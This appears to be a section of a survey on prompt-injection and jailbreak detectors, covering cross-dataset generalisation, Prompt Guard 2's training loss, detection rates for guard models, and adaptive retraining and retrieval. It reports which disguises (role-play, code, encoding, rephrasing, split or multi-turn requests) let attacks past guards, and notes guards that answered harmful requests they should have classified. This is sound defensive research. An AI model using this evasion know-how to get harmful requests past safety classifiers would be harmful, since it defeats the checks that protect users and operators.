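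A classifier can most easily learn a dataset's format instead of what makes a text an attack when the dataset contains only attacks or only harmless text. For example, if every email in the pool is harmless and every role-play scenario is a jailbreak, a classifier that learns to pass anything formatted like an email will get all the test emails right but will also pass real emails that carry injections.

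### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates scores. It pools 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Six datasets contain only attacks, five contain only harmless text, and the rest contain both. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password.

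Fomin ran each prompt through Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal values at the last token of the user's message. PIShield, described earlier, works similarly. Fomin tested the classifier in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the prompts, splits them into fifths, trains on four and tests on the other, repeating this for each fifth. The leave-one-dataset-out test trains on every dataset but one and tests on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

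The AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with the dataset left out, so a harmless prompt outranked an attack in 0.4% of pairs in the first test and 8.8% in the second.

The same thing happened with three other language models. Fomin reports a gap of 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B, 15.4 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 16.5 for Qwen 3.5 2B, though subtracting the published AUCs for the last model gives 16.9. All four classifiers scored at least 0.996 in cross-validation, so cross-validation did not show which ones would transfer badly.

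Six of the datasets come with official test prompts, which allows a comparison for each. The table gives the Llama classifier's accuracy, and its two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Trained on the same source | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
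| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

In the Enron row, which matters most to anyone who runs a filter, the classifier flagged 0.8% of the emails after training on other Enron emails and 17.4% without any in its training data. False alarms therefore rise on unfamiliar harmless text, as misses do on unfamiliar attacks.

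The failures are also hard to predict. When a dataset of injections hidden in tool outputs was left out of training, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of them and the Qwen 2B classifier caught none. The Llama classifier's recall was 90.8% on one collection of harmful requests and 42.8% on another. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so a threshold tuned on one source can work badly on the next.

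### What the classifier had learned

To see what the classifier relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A linear classifier gives each feature *j* a weight *w_j*. Fomin retrained the classifier with each dataset *i* left out in turn and compared the new weights with the old:

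*r_j* = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of *w_j*(without *i*) / *w_j*

A feature's *r* is near 1 if it keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, and low if it owes its weight to one dataset. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. Counting features with *r* below 0.5 as dependent on particular datasets, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were dependent in Llama and 44% in Gemma. The share for Llama rises from 14% to 56% as the cutoff moves from 0.3 to 0.7, so the exact figure means little. A separate classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

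Removing these features hardly changed the AUC on left-out datasets (0.867 before, 0.866 after), so they do not explain the gap on their own. Other features carried much the same information.

Fomin also tried seven standard fixes, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and training against a second network that predicts the dataset. These changed accuracy on left-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the internal values that best identify the source dataset, which raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on the tool-output injections by 34.4. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with what identifies an attack, so a developer can't cleanly delete one and keep the other.

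### What carries over to small text detectors

Fomin trained linear classifiers on a large model's internal values rather than training small text encoders, so the 8-to-16-point gap is not an estimate for a distilled student. The underlying problem still applies to small detectors, because most of them also learn from pooled public datasets. Distillation doesn't remove it, because if the teacher labels nearly every prompt in one collection as unsafe, a prompt's source still predicts its label.

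There is some direct evidence on small encoders. *GuardNet* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Ji and colleagues in which a DeBERTa-based detector's F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.90 on a different dataset. Fomin also ran four existing detectors on the benchmark: Prompt Guard 2 86M, Llama Guard 3 8B, and two more small encoders, from ProtectAI and Deepset. The table shows the share of each kind of attack that each detector caught. The two rows for the linear classifier use thresholds that match the false-positive rates of Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard.

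| Detector | Harmless flagged | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in outside data | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Linear classifier | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Linear classifier | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 4.2% | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% |
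| Deepset v2 | 82.4% | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100% |

In the study's own results, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of injections in outside data and the linear classifier caught 20.5% at an equal false-positive rate, although the introduction claims that the classifier did better. Prompt Guard 2 also did better on jailbreaks. The classifier does beat Llama Guard on everything except plain harmful requests, which are Llama Guard's speciality.

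The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. Fomin hid each dataset from the linear classifier, but the other detectors may have trained on some of these public datasets. The perfect scores on password extraction also look suspicious. Every prompt in that set includes the same system message, which forbids the model to reveal a password under any instructions. The three small encoders may have reacted to that fixed text instead of the attack.

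ProtectAI's and Deepset's detectors use the same base encoder, but ProtectAI's misses nearly all the injections in outside data, while Deepset's flags four-fifths of harmless prompts. Their training data probably explains more of this difference than their size does.

### Prompt Guard 2 on unseen sources

Meta has the strongest evidence that a small detector can generalise. It designed the private benchmark behind the Prompt Guard figures given earlier to test unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar harmless text, using datasets different from those in training. On this benchmark, recall at 1% FPR was 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard, 97.5% for Prompt Guard 2 86M and 88.7% for the 22M version. The first Prompt Guard and the 86M version have the same base model and number of parameters, so the difference in their recall comes from training.

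Meta credits a change to the loss. The energy of the detector's two outputs, *b* (benign) and *m* (malicious), is

*E* = −log(*e^b* + *e^m*)

When either number is large, the energy is strongly negative, which means that the network is very sure of its answer. Meta adds a penalty for strongly negative energy on harmless prompts. It describes the penalty only in words, but the usual form, which another team quoted below also uses, is

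penalty = (max(0, *E*₀ − *E*))²

where *E*₀ is a limit that the developer chooses. Suppose *E*₀ is −4. A harmless prompt with *b* = 3 and *m* = −1 has an energy of about −3.0 and pays no penalty. Its score is already 0.018, well below any sensible threshold. A harmless prompt with *b* = 6 and *m* = −2 has an energy of about −6.0 and pays a penalty of 4, though its score has only fallen to 0.0003.

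Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as a network becomes more certain of correct answers, so the network can keep lowering its loss by memorising whatever is typical of the harmless training text, such as the layout of an email. With the penalty, that extra certainty raises the total loss. According to Meta, the penalty discourages overfitting to harmless examples, and prompts resembling known attacks then get the highest scores even on unfamiliar data.

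This is plausible, and the 0.4% false-positive rate in Fomin's test is consistent with it. But Meta didn't publish a version trained without the penalty. It also enlarged the training data, added attacks its own testers had used against earlier versions, changed the tokenizer, and dropped the first version's broad "injection" label. Any of these could account for part of the jump. The narrower task alone should make the detector more precise.

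Meta then tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents do tasks with tools while attackers plant instructions in the data. It set each detector's threshold so that the filter reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%. At those thresholds, Prompt Guard 2 86M prevented 81.2% of attacks and the 22M version 78.4%, compared with 67.6% for the first Prompt Guard. ProtectAI's detector prevented 22.2%, Deepset's 13.5% and LLM Warden 12.9%.

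ProtectAI's low score matches its 8.0% on injections in Fomin's study, and Deepset's detector would need a very high threshold to stop disturbing the agents. Prompt Guard 2 did much worse in independent tests than in Meta's. It caught about half of Fomin's jailbreaks at a 0.4% FPR and 36.9% of injections in Shire and Kim's test, described earlier. Both tests include attacks that Prompt Guard 2 isn't meant to catch. Meta's 97.5% is best read as recall on new examples of the attacks the detector targets.

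### How large guards do on unfamiliar attacks

Large guards have the same weakness. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised each of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts in three ways without changing what it asked for. Llama Guard 8B caught 72% of the plain versions, 50% when a role-play template surrounded the request, 20% when program code did, and 12% when an encoding scrambled the text.

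A student trained on Llama Guard's labels, like the ones da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained, would probably learn to let through the disguised attacks that Llama Guard misses.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested guards on nine sets of attacks in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences. The table shows their results converted to the share of attacks caught from the prompt alone. Prompt Guard here is the first version, and Llama Guard is the original 7B model.

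| Kind of attack | Prompt Guard (86M) | Llama Guard (7B) | WildGuard (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from the web | 100% | 44% | 97% |
| Human-written templates varied by software | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| Requests with machine-optimised text attached | 92% | 61% | 98% |
| Readable prompts evolved by automated search | 58% | 52% | 98% |
| Requests rephrased by another language model | 6% | 54% | 94% |
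| Requests split into innocent-looking parts | 6% | 16% | 50% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Conversations that build up slowly, first set | 1% | 3% | 24% |
| Conversations that build up slowly, second set | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Average | 40% | 30% | 65% |

Prompt Guard's detection rate averaged 40% but was not close to that on any one set. It caught every attack in two sets and almost none in five. It detected all the publicly circulating templates but missed nearly all the prompts that another model had reworded. Some of these misses reflect its purpose, which is to detect attempts to override instructions, and a plain harmful request in Bengali contains no such attempt. WildGuard generalised much further, but it also flagged more than 10% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. None of the three guards could detect an attack spread over a conversation.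 Wang and colleagues also found that the guards built on language models caught only a modest share of 203 prompt injections.

Newer evaluations show the same spread. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard let through 3.0% of one kind of attack, 21.0% of another and at least 98.5% of multi-turn conversations. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama Guard 4 detected 49% to 100% of attacks, depending on the kind. A single recall figure for "jailbreaks" therefore depends mostly on which jailbreaks the testers chose.

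### Whether students lose more than their teachers

The cleanest comparison comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained a 149-million-parameter student from a 395-million-parameter encoder. They trained both models on two datasets and tested them on those two and eight others. With each dataset weighted equally, the student's average F1 was 0.003 below the teacher's on the two familiar datasets and 0.012 below on the eight unfamiliar ones. The gap was about four times as large on unfamiliar data, but still small. On the unfamiliar data, the student also did slightly better than a 395-million-parameter encoder trained without a teacher.

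These eight datasets are only partly unfamiliar, because one comes from the institute that made one of the training sets and contains attacks of a similar style. The scores are F1, so they don't show whether the student loses more at a low FPR. Meta's two versions of Prompt Guard 2 suggest that it can. The version with 22 million parameters has 8.8 points less recall at 1% FPR on unseen English sources than the version with 86 million, and the loss is larger in other languages. That is still far less than the 76-point gap between two detectors of the same size with different training.

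Fomin's results weakly support the same conclusion, since the gap was about twice as large for the 2B and 4B language models as for the 8B and 27B ones. But both small models belong to the Qwen family, so the family may matter more than the size.

Young (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts give a harmful request a professional setting, such as academic research or a corporate security check. The first column below gives the share of harmless prompts flagged, and the others give accuracy. The last row shows the scores a guard would get by flagging everything.

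| Guard | Harmless flagged | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 35.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2.7% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 5.7% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4.1% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 34.3% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 12.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 8.2% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8.8% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
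| *Flagging every prompt* | *100%* | *61.5%* | *93.1%* |

Qwen3Guard 8B fell by 57.2 points, the most of any guard, and Young suggests that it may have been trained on the public test prompts. The smaller Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models had higher overall accuracy than the larger ones, so Young also suggests that small guards may generalise better.

The data doesn't support that. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are meant to be harmful, so a guard that flags prompts readily does well on them. Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop in performance from public to new prompts, and they are also the two guards that flagged more than a third of harmless prompts. ShieldGemma 2B did slightly worse than the 9B version on the new prompts. The 2B version's overall accuracy also changed by 20.7 points when Young reworded the instructions around each prompt, more than the 7.7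 points between the two sizes.

The high false-alarm rate Young found for the 1B Llama Guard may also come from the set-up. On English prompts, Fedorov et al. and da Cruz Filho et al. found rates about a third as high or lower.

It is also debatable whether some of the new prompts are attacks. In one, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a vendor database. Two annotators might agree to call this an attack, but a guard could still reasonably let it through. The gap between public and new prompts therefore reflects both memorised benchmarks and a harder, vaguer task, and Young acknowledges that the study can't separate the two. Qwen3Guard's drop is too large to dismiss, but it isn't an estimate of how much the guard memorised.

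Young found that Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B answered the request instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of responses, respectively. A small encoder can't fail this way because it outputs only a score.

Evaluations from 2026 don't show a consistent advantage for small or large detectors. On BabelSafe's newly generated prompts, Qwen3Guard's 0.6B and 8B versions caught almost the same small share of disguised violations. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on encoded attack requests and on the reasoning and answers that followed. None defended well at every stage, and the 0.6B and 4B versions of Qwen3Guard both had an F1 of zero on the reasoning. A larger model seems to help with rare languages and subtle wording, but much less with kinds of attack that are missing from the training data.

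### Retraining on each new attack

Attackers can also study a known detector and search for malicious prompts it misses. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who bypassed twelve published defences this way. Since no fixed detector stays current, several teams try to update their models sooner after a new attack appears.

Yang and colleagues automated the first step, which is noticing that a prompt is unusual. Their guard is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. It trained on about 19,000 ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, with 17,000 jailbreaks as examples of unusual input and the energy penalty above to keep the two groups apart. For each new prompt, the guard takes a list of internal values, *f*, and measures how far it lies from the average list, *μ*, of the safe or unsafe training prompts:

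*d* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

The matrix Σ records how much the values vary across training prompts, so a difference counts for more in directions where they vary little. The guard keeps the smaller of the two distances and treats the prompt as new if that distance exceeds 99% of the distances in training. This method detected 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks in ten styles. The published precision of 96.8% implies that it also marked about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as new.

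That second figure would cause trouble on live traffic. With a million requests and one attack in a thousand, about 955 attacks and 35,000 harmless requests would look new. Someone would have to separate the two before any update, because the updates in the experiment used only real attack prompts.

The guard processed such prompts one at a time and reached its best detection rate on held-out examples of the same attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. When one guard learned all ten attacks in sequence, it caught all the held-out examples of each. Yang and colleagues tested it on each attack just after it had learned that attack, so the result doesn't show whether the guard still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth.

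A second problem is that a model that sees only attacks can reach 100% by flagging everything. The team checked for this with 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. Their guard kept an F1 of about 0.85, compared with 0.80 for Llama Guard 8B. If "unsafe" is the positive class, flagging all 954 prompts would also give 0.80. The version of their guard in which they updated every parameter, instead of a small added set, scored 0.80 too. The 0.85 shows that the guard was not flagging everything, but the study doesn't report how many harmless prompts it flagged after the updates.

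Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, train on harmless examples as well. Their system has updated a 1.7-billion-parameter guard at the security company Sangfor since April 2026. Each round has five steps:

1. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Some come from customers and security forums, and some from a monitor that groups live conversations unlike anything in the training data.
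2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, mostly split between Chinese and English. For a new style of jailbreak, they rewrite both harmful and harmless requests in that style, so that the style alone doesn't count as a threat.
3. Automated checks reject malformed or mislabelled examples and send them back for repair.
4. The current guard scores the batch, and the system changes the mix to concentrate on the side where the guard makes more mistakes.
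5. The system retrains the guard, diagnoses what is still wrong, and either repeats a step or releases the new version.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. In tests on six of those threats, the updated guard beat fixed guards with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters and another adaptive system.

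That comparison shows that fast retraining works, but it doesn't test generalisation, because the 1.7B guard had trained on thousands of examples of each threat and the fixed guards had no such training. Somebody also has to notice a threat before a detector can be retrained on it. Ming and colleagues point out that detectors of unusual text, like the one Yang and colleagues built, can miss a new kind of harm phrased in ordinary words, such as a request for gambling tips. Their monitor looks for unfamiliar topics instead, but it waits until at least 30 similar conversations have accumulated.

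### Looking up recent examples at run time

A developer can avoid retraining by letting the detector look up labelled examples. ADRAG, built by Guo and colleagues, keeps a collection of past queries with their labels. For each new query, it finds the most similar examples and puts them before the query, so the small encoder reads them together. Adding an example changes the detector's input at once, without changing its parameters. The collection grows from user reports, reviewers' labels and synthetic examples based on a written policy. A reported query enters only if enough people and grading models have labelled it and all of them agree.

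Retrieval can also reduce false alarms. If a music app receives a request for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed", a detector might flag it as a sign of self-harm unless it retrieves information showing that the phrase is a song title. But retrieval can also mislead the detector, since a query about disliking the colour black could retrieve a racist remark with nearly the same words.

To measure what retrieval contributes, the team trained several versions on one jailbreak dataset and tested them on that dataset and five others. The averages are weighted by dataset size.

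| Version | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no retrieval | 395M | 0.557 |
| With retrieved examples | 395M | 0.563 |
| With retrieved examples, some deliberately misleading | 395M | 0.600 |
| Student distilled from the previous version | 149M | 0.592 |

Retrieval alone added only 0.006. On a hate speech dataset, it lowered F1 from 0.528 to 0.471 because 71% of the retrieved contexts were misleading. Most of the gain came from training the encoder on bad examples as well as good ones, so that it learned when to ignore them. The student kept most of this gain with less than half the parameters.

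These figures don't measure how much recall improves after someone adds a few examples of a new attack, which is the benefit that matters most for such attacks. Retrieval should work well when attackers reuse a template. *GuardrailAgent*, which also retrieves similar prompts, detected every attack built on two fixed templates. Ming and colleagues object that a system can't store an attack before somebody has seen it, and that stored examples help little against variants.

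Guo and colleagues ran ADRAG on data-center GPUs, where the lookup takes about 2 milliseconds and the whole check less than 6. On a CPU, reading the retrieved text would take much longer. With a 30-token query and ten retrieved queries of the same length, the encoder has to read 330 tokens instead of 30, which increases its computation at least elevenfold.
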